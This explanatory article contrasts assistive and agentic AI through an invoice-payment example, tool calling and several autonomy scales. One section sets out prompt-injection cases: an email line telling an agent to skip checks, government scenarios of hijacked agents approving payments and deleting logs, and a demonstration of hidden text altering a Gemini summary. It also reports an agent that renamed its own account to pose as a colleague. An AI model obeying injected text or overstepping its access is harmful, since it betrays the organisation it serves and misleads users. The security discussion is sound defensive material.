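# Assistive AI and Agentic AI: The Difference Between Suggesting and Acting

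## Assistive and agentic AI, shown on one task

An assistive AI system produces a summary, a draft or a recommendation, and its output has no effect outside the conversation or document until a person acts on it. An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out several steps, some of which change things in other systems. It may send an email, edit a customer's file or move money. Most current products of both kinds run on a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any text plausibly, for example by following a question with an answer or an instruction with a result.

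On its own, a language model only turns text into text. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) write that models become consequential agents when the systems around them let their output change something outside the model. Those systems give the model tools to call and credentials to use them.

A copilot is an assistive system built into a work program, such as a word processor or an accounting package, that drafts or proposes while the person does the work. Some products kept the name after gaining agentic functions, which causes much confusion. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system, not the developer that built it. A hospital that buys a note-taking assistant is a deployer, and so is a company that has an agent process its invoices.

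### One invoice, four arrangements

A mid-sized company buys packaging from a regular supplier. Its accounts department receives an email with an invoice for $8,400 and a request to pay it into a new account because the supplier has supposedly changed banks. The request may be genuine, or a thief may have broken into the supplier's mailbox, copied last month's invoice and changed the account number. The email looks the same either way, so a careful clerk would phone the supplier on a number the company already had. The company could use AI for this task in at least four ways.

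The lightest tool is a summarizer. It reads the clerk's inbox and adds two lines above the message, noting an invoice for $8,400 and new bank details. It changes only the text on the screen, and the clerk makes every decision, including whether to believe the email and when to pay. If the summary leaves out the new bank details, the clerk may pay the account already on file. That prevents a theft if the email is fraudulent, but delays the supplier's money if it is real. The clerk can still check the original email with one click, and has to open the invoice, enter the account number and release the money. Any of those steps may reveal the mistake before the payment goes out.

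A copilot inside the accounting program does more of the work. It reads the invoice and fills in a payment form with the supplier's name, the amount and the new account number. The form stays a draft until the clerk presses the button. Because the clerk still decides whether money leaves the company, this too is an assistive system. But the clerk now starts with a completed form for a payment to an account nobody has verified, and no longer copies the number out by hand, which was one chance to notice that it was new. A clerk who checks the draft can still see the error before releasing the payment.

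In the next arrangement, the company gives an agent the goal of processing incoming invoices and requires it to ask before paying. The agent opens the email, finds the purchase order, confirms that the goods arrived and that $8,400 was the agreed price, prepares the payment and drafts a reply. It then shows the clerk an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse this one payment. If the clerk approves, the agent pays. The clerk makes that final decision, but the agent has already decided which records to look at, whether a changed bank account needed a separate check, and what to put in the prompt.

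The clerk can catch an error at that prompt if it shows that the account is new. Catching it also depends on what the agent did while preparing the payment. If the company required approval for payments but forgot to require it for edits to the supplier's record, the new account may already be on file before the clerk sees anything, and the proposed payment will match the record.

Finally, the company can remove the prompt. Within minutes, the agent checks the order, updates the supplier's record, pays and replies, while the clerk watches a dashboard that lists this invoice among many others. People who write about oversight would say that the clerk has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Nobody at the company decides on this particular payment, because somebody decided when setting up the agent that invoices of this sort could go through. A quick clerk may spot the invoice and stop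 the transfer while the bank is still processing it. Otherwise the company discovers the error when the real supplier writes to ask for its money, perhaps weeks later. In the meantime, the next payment can also go to the thief because the supplier's record is still wrong.

The same language model could be used in all four arrangements. A better model might judge the bank details more sceptically, but its power to pay would be unchanged. Zhu and Cai complain that people use "more agentic" for at least four different changes: a stronger model, richer software around it, a longer task, or access to a more consequential environment. None of these implies the others. For example, a deployer can give a weak model broad credentials or a strong model no authority to act.

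Their scale of delegated authority runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes the state of things. The summarizer and the copilot belong at the recommendation end, and the agent with the dashboard belongs at the direct-action end. The agent that asks first fits less neatly. The middle of the scale combines approval with reversibility, but this agent may offer only approval, because a company that has sent $8,400 to a thief may not get it back.

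### No agreed definition of an agent

Official bodies have not settled on one definition of an agent. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) defines agents as AI systems that can create content and also operate autonomously, accomplishing complex tasks and making instant decisions as conditions change. This definition easily separates the summarizer from the agent with the dashboard. It is less helpful for classifying the agent that stops at a prompt, because that agent works autonomously for nine steps and then waits at the tenth.

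In *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, collects the features that existing definitions of "AI agents" and "agentic AI" cite most often, maps them to its older definition of an AI system, and reports both shared traits and differences. According to the OECD's summary of that work, *What agentic AI is and does*, the common understanding of what qualifies as an agent is still changing as the technology does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares legal frameworks with the technical workings of agents. It covers many official texts, including documents from the European Commission, the US standards institute NIST, the British data protection regulator, Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales.

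The meaning of "agentic" matters because buyers rely on the word. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes "agentic AI" as an umbrella term that covers everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows. It warns that organisations may end up with capabilities that do not match their needs and risks they have not accounted for. With such a loose definition, a vendor could sell both the summarizer and the agent that pays as agentic AI. The accounts department would learn more by asking what the product can change before anyone at the company approves it.

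### One product on both sides of the line

That question has become harder to answer from a product's name, because a single product can now both suggest and act. Microsoft's office software is the clearest example. In May 2023, Microsoft opened early access to Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant for its office programs, and announced a shift "from AI on 'autopilot' to AI as copilot" (Microsoft, 2023). Its product names have since moved in the opposite direction, from "copilot" towards "autopilot".

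Microsoft followed Copilot with Cowork, which it announced in March 2026 and built with technology from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork*, the user states an outcome, and Cowork plans the work and carries it out in the background. In its user guide, Microsoft promises a completed result, "not just a draft or recommendation". The user can pause Cowork at checkpoints, see the actions it recommends and approve changes before they take effect. In one of the company's examples, Cowork reviews a crowded calendar, asks what the user wants to prioritise and proposes changes. Like the agent that asks before paying, it waits for approval, then accepts, declines or reschedules the meetings itself.

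Microsoft next announced Autopilot on 25 September 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, described it as an always-on agent that customers pay for by usage. A few days later, *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reported plans for a private preview at the end of that month. On 17 November, at Microsoft's annual Ignite conference, Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Autopilot was beginning to roll out to a wider group, customers in the company's early-access programme, Frontier.

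The main difference between Autopilot and Cowork is that nobody has to start Autopilot each time. According to Microsoft (2026), it can watch message channels, follow up on emails and run recurring work without waiting for a prompt. Microsoft's showcase example, which is similar to the invoice task, is a full supplier review. Autopilot builds the schedule, then handles the preparation, meetings and follow-ups, including messages to stakeholders. Each Autopilot has its own identity and a named manager, and the system logs its actions under its own name. In the October round-up of new features, Microsoft (2026) adds that it has its own account, mailbox and files. An ordinary copilot needs none of this, because anything done with its draft is done under the user's name.

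Autopilot often asks the user before it acts. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) describes it flagging a supplier's purchase order that needs a decision by a deadline and laying out the actions the user can take. It also builds an expense report from receipts in the inbox, enters the items in a web application, and checks with the user before submitting. But according to the same page, a customer's administrators can set whether the agent's actions are approved automatically. An administrator who may never see a particular invoice can therefore move the agent from the arrangement with a prompt towards the one with a dashboard, without installing anything new.

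Even the older parts of Copilot can now act as well as suggest. The October round-up describes Chat, Copilot's question-and-answer part, as able to answer questions, write first drafts and "take actions". According to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), when a request in Chat needs more than an answer, Copilot offers to move it to Cowork, and the user only has to agree. Cowork tasks can also run on a schedule or when a chosen event occurs. In customer service, Copilot drafts replies and holds its updates to a case until someone has reviewed them, while agents on the same platform create, update and close cases. An employee who says they "used Copilot" on the $8,400 invoice might mean any of the first three arrangements, or the fourth if they have early access to Autopilot.

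### How much people already hand over

Many of the features Microsoft has announced are not yet generally available, and the company is still testing its fully autonomous tools. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 separate features in the conference's announcements and found 76 generally available, most of them for the Azure cloud service rather than office programs. Autopilot was among the features that still needed early access, an extra licence or both.

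Cowork has spread much further. Microsoft says nearly 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use it. That figure counts companies, not users, so a firm where one department tries Cowork on its calendars may count as much as one whose finance team relies on it. Microsoft gives a headcount for one customer, the drug maker Lilly, where more than 5,000 people use Cowork every month.

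The better evidence on what people delegate comes from programming, where agents caught on early. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts. The agent took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. These included reading files, editing code and running commands. A prompt from an expert in the subject led to about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice.

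Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the figures depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. They also exclude sessions that ran with no person taking part, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so people probably delegate more overall than these figures show.

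Anthropic summarizes the split as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. This often works well in software, where tests can catch a bad choice of file before anyone relies on the code. It works less well in the accounts department. The clerk would make the planning decision, which is to pay the packaging supplier. Choosing which account to pay looks like a detail of execution, but a wrong choice would send the whole $8,400 to the wrong place.

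## How a model that writes text becomes a system that changes records

A summarizer calls the model once to read the supplier's email and write two lines. In an agent, the software around the model calls it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and the current state of the task, and the model plans and writes a request for an operation. Other software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which either writes another request or ends the task.

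That request is a tool call, a structured message that names an operation and gives its details, such as which file to read or how much to pay into which account. The developer decides in advance which operations exist and what form the details must take. The model chooses when to use them, but it "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It receives only a description of each tool and, after a call, the result. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same split for the models it hosts: the model decides to call a tool, and the customer's application or AWS runs it.

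The cycle takes only a few lines of code. The application sends the model the conversation so far and the list of tools. If the reply contains tool calls, the application runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends it all back. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool calls for it to run, usually because the model has written its final answer. An agent therefore tracks the state of its task largely by rereading a growing transcript of its own requests and their results. If an early entry is wrong, the model reads the mistake again in every later round.

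### The invoice, call by call

Agents in different accounting products have different tools, so the tool names in this table are illustrative. The table shows the calls made by the agent that pays the $8,400 invoice without asking.

| Call | What the software does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Returns the message, the invoice and the new bank details | Nothing |
| `find_purchase_order` | Returns the order, with an agreed price of $8,400 | Nothing |
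| `check_delivery` | Confirms that the warehouse received the packaging | Nothing |
| `get_supplier` | Returns the supplier's record, with the old account number | Nothing |
| `update_supplier` | Replaces the old account number with the new one | The company's records |
| `create_payment` | Tells the bank to pay $8,400 into the account on file | The company's money |
| `send_email` | Tells the supplier that the payment is on its way | What an outsider has been told |

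After `get_supplier`, the transcript contains two account numbers and nothing to show which one is right. This agent has no tool for phoning the supplier, so it can stop, leave a question for the clerk, or carry on with what it has. If it carries on, the model writes the `update_supplier` call as a few words of text in the required form, just as it wrote the previous four calls. This call matters more only because the accounting system responds to it by changing the supplier's record.

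Every call in the table succeeds technically. The account exists, the amount matches the order and the bank accepts the payment. Zhu and Cai point out that a call can be valid in form but wrong in content, and that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to a result nobody would have permitted. A company might reasonably let an agent update suppliers' details and pay matched invoices from known suppliers. Together, those two permissions let whoever writes the email choose which account receives the payment.

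With an approval prompt, the model writes the same `create_payment` call as before, but the application holds it until the clerk answers.

### Instructions, memory, connections and sub-agents

Several other parts affect which calls the model writes. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, starts with instructions, the text that sets out an agent's role and limits. A deployer can write a detailed procedure, such as one requiring that any change of bank details go to a named person, or can tell the agent to use its own judgement. Either way, the instructions are more text for the model to read, so they make some calls more likely than others but don't prevent any.

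An agent's transcript serves as its short-term memory, and some agents also have long-term memory in the form of stored notes that they can retrieve in later tasks. Because a model can read only so much text at once, software often condenses the older parts of a long transcript. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work through long tasks, points out that a method that keeps what the task needs can drop a safety rule that never comes up until the agent breaks it. For example, an agent that started the morning with a rule about changed bank accounts could lose it by the two-hundredth invoice if none of the earlier ones involved a change.

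Connection protocols are shared formats that agents use to find and call tools. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A software company can publish an MCP server for its accounting package instead of building a separate connection for each compatible agent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. A second protocol, Agent2Agent, lets agents pass tasks to one another. As Zhu and Cai stress, neither protocol shows that a tool is trustworthy, or that a task marked "completed" produced what the user wanted.

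Agents can also use other agents as tools. In one pattern that IMDA describes, a supervising agent assigns parts of the job to specialists. One sub-agent might extract the details from the invoice, another check them against the order and a third make the payment. The company can then give each sub-agent only the permissions it needs, so that the one reading outside email cannot pay anyone. But the paying agent receives only what the reading agent passed on from the email. A checking agent that reads the same misleading material may well make the same mistake, so adding one helps less than it seems to.

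### Write access, credentials and persistence

A model with no tools can make a false statement about a bank account, but it cannot put the error into a record. That requires write access, meaning permission to change data as well as read it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) surveys 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and similarly separates those that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which modify something outside the agent. An agent without action tools may still deceive its user into making a harmful change, but it cannot make that change itself.

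Stein found that action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, and about 90% of them were for software development, so the shift reflects the work of programmers more than that of accounts departments. Much of the shift came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. With one of these, the agent can open the accounting program and type the new number into the form, so it no longer needs `update_supplier`.

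Write access works only if the other system accepts the agent's request, which requires credentials. A bank's software will not make a payment, however convincing the wording of the request, unless it comes with a key, token or login that the software recognises. The software checks whether the credential is valid and covers the payment, but it cannot check whether anyone thought about the account number. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool for it or supplies login details or access tokens. Tools and credentials together determine an agent's action space, the set of actions open to it, which is separate from its discretion, or how much it decides for itself.

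The person who uses an agent may not be the person who gave it access. Anthropic says that an administrator can now authorize an MCP connection once for a whole organisation. Employees then inherit access through their existing groups, and the connection works when they first log in. This spares everyone a tedious setup, but a clerk could start using an agent with access to the supplier database without being asked whether it should have that access.

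These permissions matter more when a system persists over time. Zhu and Cai distinguish several things that can last: a conversation, a paused task, stored memories, learned procedures, changes in the outside world, and the authority to act. They treat lasting authority as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because a scheduled agent can keep changing live systems after policies have changed or its assumptions no longer hold. Next month, for example, the agent reads the false account number in the supplier's record, treats it as an established fact, and still has a working credential.

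### Errors over many steps

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is then *p*^*n*. At 99% reliability per step, an agent would complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 50-step task about 60%, and a 100-step task about 37%.

Solving the same formula for length shows that an agent reaches a success rate *s* on tasks of ln *s* / ln *p* steps. It has an even chance of finishing 34 steps at 98% reliability per step, 69 at 99%, and nearly 700 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step, which look unimpressive on short tests, can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

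But the formula assumes constant accuracy, independent steps and no self-correction. The same paper reports that models' accuracy is not constant on long tasks and that they may correct their mistakes. Researchers still dispute whether the failure rate stays steady over real tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive element. Ord later concluded that failure rates probably fall as a task goes on.

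Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data do not support that conclusion either, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure per step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. After 50 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so over 90% of the surviving runs are easy ones. The average failure rate among survivors has dropped from about 2.6% per step to about 0.5%, though no task has become safer.

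Zhao also tested whether the length of a task affects its early steps. In four experiments on two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop. The task was artificial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to office work. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate an agent's reliability on long jobs by measuring it on short ones and multiplying.

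Self-correction counteracts the build-up of errors over many steps. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that completed such a task by dividing it into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors as the work proceeded. Without correction, even 99.9999% reliability per step would give only a 37% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

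Agents do not always use the chance to recover, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually, the agents made a new plan based on the same false assumption. Because the study covered only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover. The researchers also used a language model to classify the runs and did not compare its classifications with those of several human readers.

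One run they describe, from a simulated software company, shows how such errors connect. The agent had to get some information from a colleague called Alex Turner through the company's chat program. It was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to somebody else and waited for Alex to reply. It was still waiting when the run ended 81 turns later. It is hard to say which of these steps the 99% should apply to, because the software accepted the renaming and the message, and each later decision to wait would have made sense if Alex had received the question.

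The formula also counts all failures alike, a flaw that matters more for the invoice. If `find_purchase_order` returns the wrong order, the agent can search again with little harm done. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. A payment is more like the email. Wang and colleagues note that restoring an agent to an earlier saved state does not reverse what it has done elsewhere, and that the restored agent may issue the same payment again. Conventional payment software often guards against this by attaching the same identifying key to every retry, so the bank can discard duplicates. But a model writes its request afresh each time, possibly in a different form, so the old key may no longer match.

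One agent could make five mistakes in 50 steps, correct them all and pay the right supplier, while another could make a single mistake, in `update_supplier`, and lose $8,400. Average reliability per step is therefore a poor guide for the accounts department. The department would learn more by checking how often the agent gets the few irreversible calls right, and whether anything catches errors before those calls are made.

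### Hostile text and the confused deputy

Besides the false account number, the email could contain text written for the agent, such as a sentence claiming that the company has already verified the change and that the agent should skip its usual checks. Security specialists call this prompt injection. An injected instruction can change what the agent is trying to do, rather than just giving it a false fact.

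Prompt injection works because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It receives the deployer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can prevent the older attack completely by having the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data and never execute it. Developers can make prompt injection harder by labeling outside material and training models to give priority to real instructions, but David C thinks they may never eliminate it.

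Prompt injection is a new form of a problem decades older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into something a computer can run, was allowed to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

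Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the company and the user and could not keep the two separate. The code was correct when programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. Hardy's preferred remedy was to attach permission to the request, so that a user who named an output file would also have to supply the right to write to it. That works for a compiler, which handles file names predictably. But David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, since any text they read may influence how they use their authority.

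Government security agencies apply the idea to a case much like the invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other "Five Eyes" intelligence partners. The paper describes a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it sets the agent up. Over time, other agents come to rely on this agent's output.

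An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The tool looks low-risk, but it lets the attacker borrow the agent's privileges by sending it carefully worded requests. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs record actions by a trusted agent with valid credentials, which delays discovery. This scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it shows that the attacker doesn't need to break into the bank or steal the finance director's password, because the organisation has already connected a weak tool to a powerful agent.

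A second scenario in the guidance is even closer to Hardy's story, since it involves no compromised software. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install updates on company devices. A malicious insider who is not on the privileged IT team asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider could not have deleted the logs directly, but the agent had permission to, and nothing checked who had made the request.

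The harm depends on which tools the model can use. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do. For the invoice agent, that means treating everyone who can email the accounts department as a possible user of `update_supplier`. Most of them will never try to misuse it, and a good model will resist many who do. But while a better model makes an attack less likely to succeed, anyone with the company's email address can still attempt one.

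### Is a read-only summarizer safe?

Without the three tools that change things, the system is close to the summarizer. Hostile text can no longer make the system update the supplier's record or pay the thief, but it can still change the summary, which the clerk may act on.

In July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI products, published a demonstration in which text hidden in an email caused Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail to add a false security warning to its summary, with a phone number for the reader to call. Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the method against real users. The attack did not require Gemini to have permission to change anything, because an attacker could have relied on the reader, who had requested the summary from a familiar product, to make the call.

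The same method could turn the clerk's two-line summary into a statement that the supplier had confirmed its new account by phone. The company would still be better off than with the agent, because the clerk makes the payment. An attacker would have to fool both the model and the clerk, although fooling the model might make the clerk easier to fool.

A summarizer with access to confidential material and a way to send it out can also do harm without anyone acting on its output. IMDA counts leaks among the risks of connecting an agent to outside services, even when the agent changes no records. Buyers therefore have reason to ask what "read-only" covers. A web lookup tool may count as reading, but each lookup sends an address, including any information the model has put in it, to somebody else's server.

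## The degrees between suggesting and acting

Engineers once assumed that either a person or a machine did a task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that researchers only later began to discuss levels in between, as a way of keeping operators involved. Dividing AI into assistive and agentic systems can look like a return to the earlier two options, but a clerk may face a summary, a draft, an approval prompt or a dashboard. It is therefore fair to ask whether a line separates suggesting from acting or whether they are only the two ends of a scale.

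### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Computers of the time could not do this work alone but could take over parts of it. An operator might steer the arm by hand, or press a button and let a stored program unscrew a nut and drop it in a box.

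Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways to divide deciding and acting between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the later version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which people usually quote.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
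| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if they ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The exact wording matters most in the middle of the scale. At level 5, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7, it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human". The 1978 version of level 6 gave the person more time, since the computer had to inform them "in plenty of time to stop it".

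Suppose the person has gone to lunch. At level 5, the computer does nothing until they return. At level 6, it acts when the time runs out, and at level 7 it has already acted. The scale therefore has a dividing line between levels 5 and 6, above which a person's silence counts as approval.

How much level 6 differs from level 7 depends on how much notice a person gets and when it arrives. A day's notice and thirty seconds' notice at three in the morning both count as level 6, but only the first gives someone who reads their messages a real chance to stop the action.

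The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale does not measure how much damage an action could do. A program that quietly deletes old log files therefore ranks higher, at level 8 or above, than one that transfers a company's savings and promptly reports it, which ranks at level 7.

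### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and his co-authors, including Sheridan, dealt with part of this problem by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In their model, each stage has its own level of automation, so describing a system takes four ratings instead of one.

A car's satnav, for example, gathers and analyses traffic data without help from the driver. It then recommends a route, which is about level 4 for choosing an action, but leaves the last stage, steering the car, to the driver. A thermostat does much less analysis, since it only compares two temperatures, but it switches on the boiler without asking anyone. Only the thermostat acts by itself, although most people would call the satnav the more sophisticated device.

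The difference between assistive and agentic AI depends mainly on the last stage, the action itself. A developer can automate the reading, the analysis and even the choice almost completely and still leave the action to a person. An agent that asks before paying an invoice comes close to this. Parasuraman and colleagues warn, however, that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can require them to coordinate with the machine in new ways. Someone who no longer gathers the evidence, for instance, has to judge a recommendation from whatever the system passes on.

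The four stages describe a satnav better than they describe an AI agent. An agent goes through them repeatedly in a single task, and one tool call can belong to two stages. When a coding agent runs an unfamiliar program to find out what it does, the agent is gathering information by acting. If the program deletes files, the agent has changed something before reaching what its designer may have considered the action stage.

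### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's remaining role.

To show that autonomy can vary on its own, they keep everything else the same. Their imaginary agent always has the same model, computer and tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

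At level 1, the user is an **operator** who plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code. Feng and colleagues think the "copilot" metaphor suits this level.

At level 2, the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might delegate the reading but keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.

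At level 3, the user is a **consultant**. The agent leads the work and asks which parts of the literature deserve more attention. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take control or edit the work directly.

At level 4, the user is an **approver**. The agent chooses the datasets and the form of the report by itself. It contacts the user only when it needs a password or permission for a consequential action, or when it cannot get past an obstacle. For example, it might settle on a casual document with bullet points and ask only for confirmation, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

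At level 5, the user is an **observer**. The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can read its activity logs or press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence the work.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the available tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

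Their claim is more convincing about reducing an agent's autonomy than about increasing it. A developer can always make a capable agent ask more often, and can just as easily make a weak agent ask less often, but the weak agent's results may be useless. Capability therefore still limits how much autonomy a sensible deployer would give.

The test Feng and colleagues propose has the same difficulty. Evaluators would give an agent a set of tasks to do without help and rate it at level 5 if it reached a required score. If it fell short, they would let a user approve or reject its actions, then let the user give advice, and so on until it passed. Two agents with identical rules for consulting the user could therefore receive different ratings because one had a better model. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which may differ from how much say its designer gave the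 user.

The line between suggesting and acting is also harder to find on this scale than on the older one. A level 3 agent might search and download for an hour without asking permission. A level 4 agent has to stop for certain actions, but the user can choose them beforehand, so two level 4 agents may have very different limits. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so in a large system, software could approve everything a level 4 agent does without a person making any of the decisions.

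### When the car is driving

The scale for automated driving has a much clearer dividing line. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published it in January 2014 as standard J3016, with six levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2, it handles both, such as by keeping to the centre of a lane while matching the speed of the car in front. At level 3, it does all of the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. A level 4 car does not need that person but still drives itself only under certain conditions, and a level 5 car can drive itself wherever a human could drive.

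SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the standard, calls the step from level 2 to level 3 a "key distinction". A later version of SAE's chart, reproduced in PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that at level 2 "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, while at level 3 "you are not driving", even if you are in the driver's seat. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, makes the same distinction, changing "You drive, you monitor" to "System drives".

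A passenger might not notice the difference between a level 2 car and a level 3 car, because in both the software may be steering and braking while the person behind the wheel does nothing visible. But at level 2 that person has to watch the road constantly and step in when necessary, while at level 3 the system monitors the road and alerts the person if they need to take over.

This line differs from the one between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A level 2 car does not ask permission for each movement of the steering wheel, so by their standard it already acts without approval. The driving scale still classifies its features as driver support, because the person is responsible for noticing when something goes wrong. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that sends emails without asking would count as support if its user had to watch every message go out. Whether a system counts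 as acting therefore depends partly on whether the test is permission or monitoring.

A single scale suits cars because the system's powers stay largely fixed. From level 2 upwards, it always controls steering, acceleration and braking. SAE International also leaves the choice of destination out of its definition of the driving task, so even a level 5 car can go where a person tells it to. An office agent's powers are much less predictable. It might have access to a shared calendar on Monday and to the company's bank account on Tuesday, yet consult people just as often on both days.

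### Action space and discretion

Singapore's framework uses separate scales for an agent's action space and its discretion, which IMDA calls autonomy. An agent's action space is smallest in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which its tools cannot affect any other system. It is larger if the agent can reach a company's internal systems, and larger still if it can reach outside services. Permission to change data also expands it more than permission to read data.

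IMDA illustrates the two scales with four versions of a software engineering agent. The first can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them, so it has a small action space and little discretion. The second can search and read any file to diagnose a problem but cannot change anything, so it has more discretion in a similarly small action space. The third can browse the web and modify files but must get human approval at each step, follow a fixed procedure, or both, so it has a large action space but little discretion. The fourth has the largest action space and the most discretion, and it browses the web, writes and tests code, and releases new features independently.

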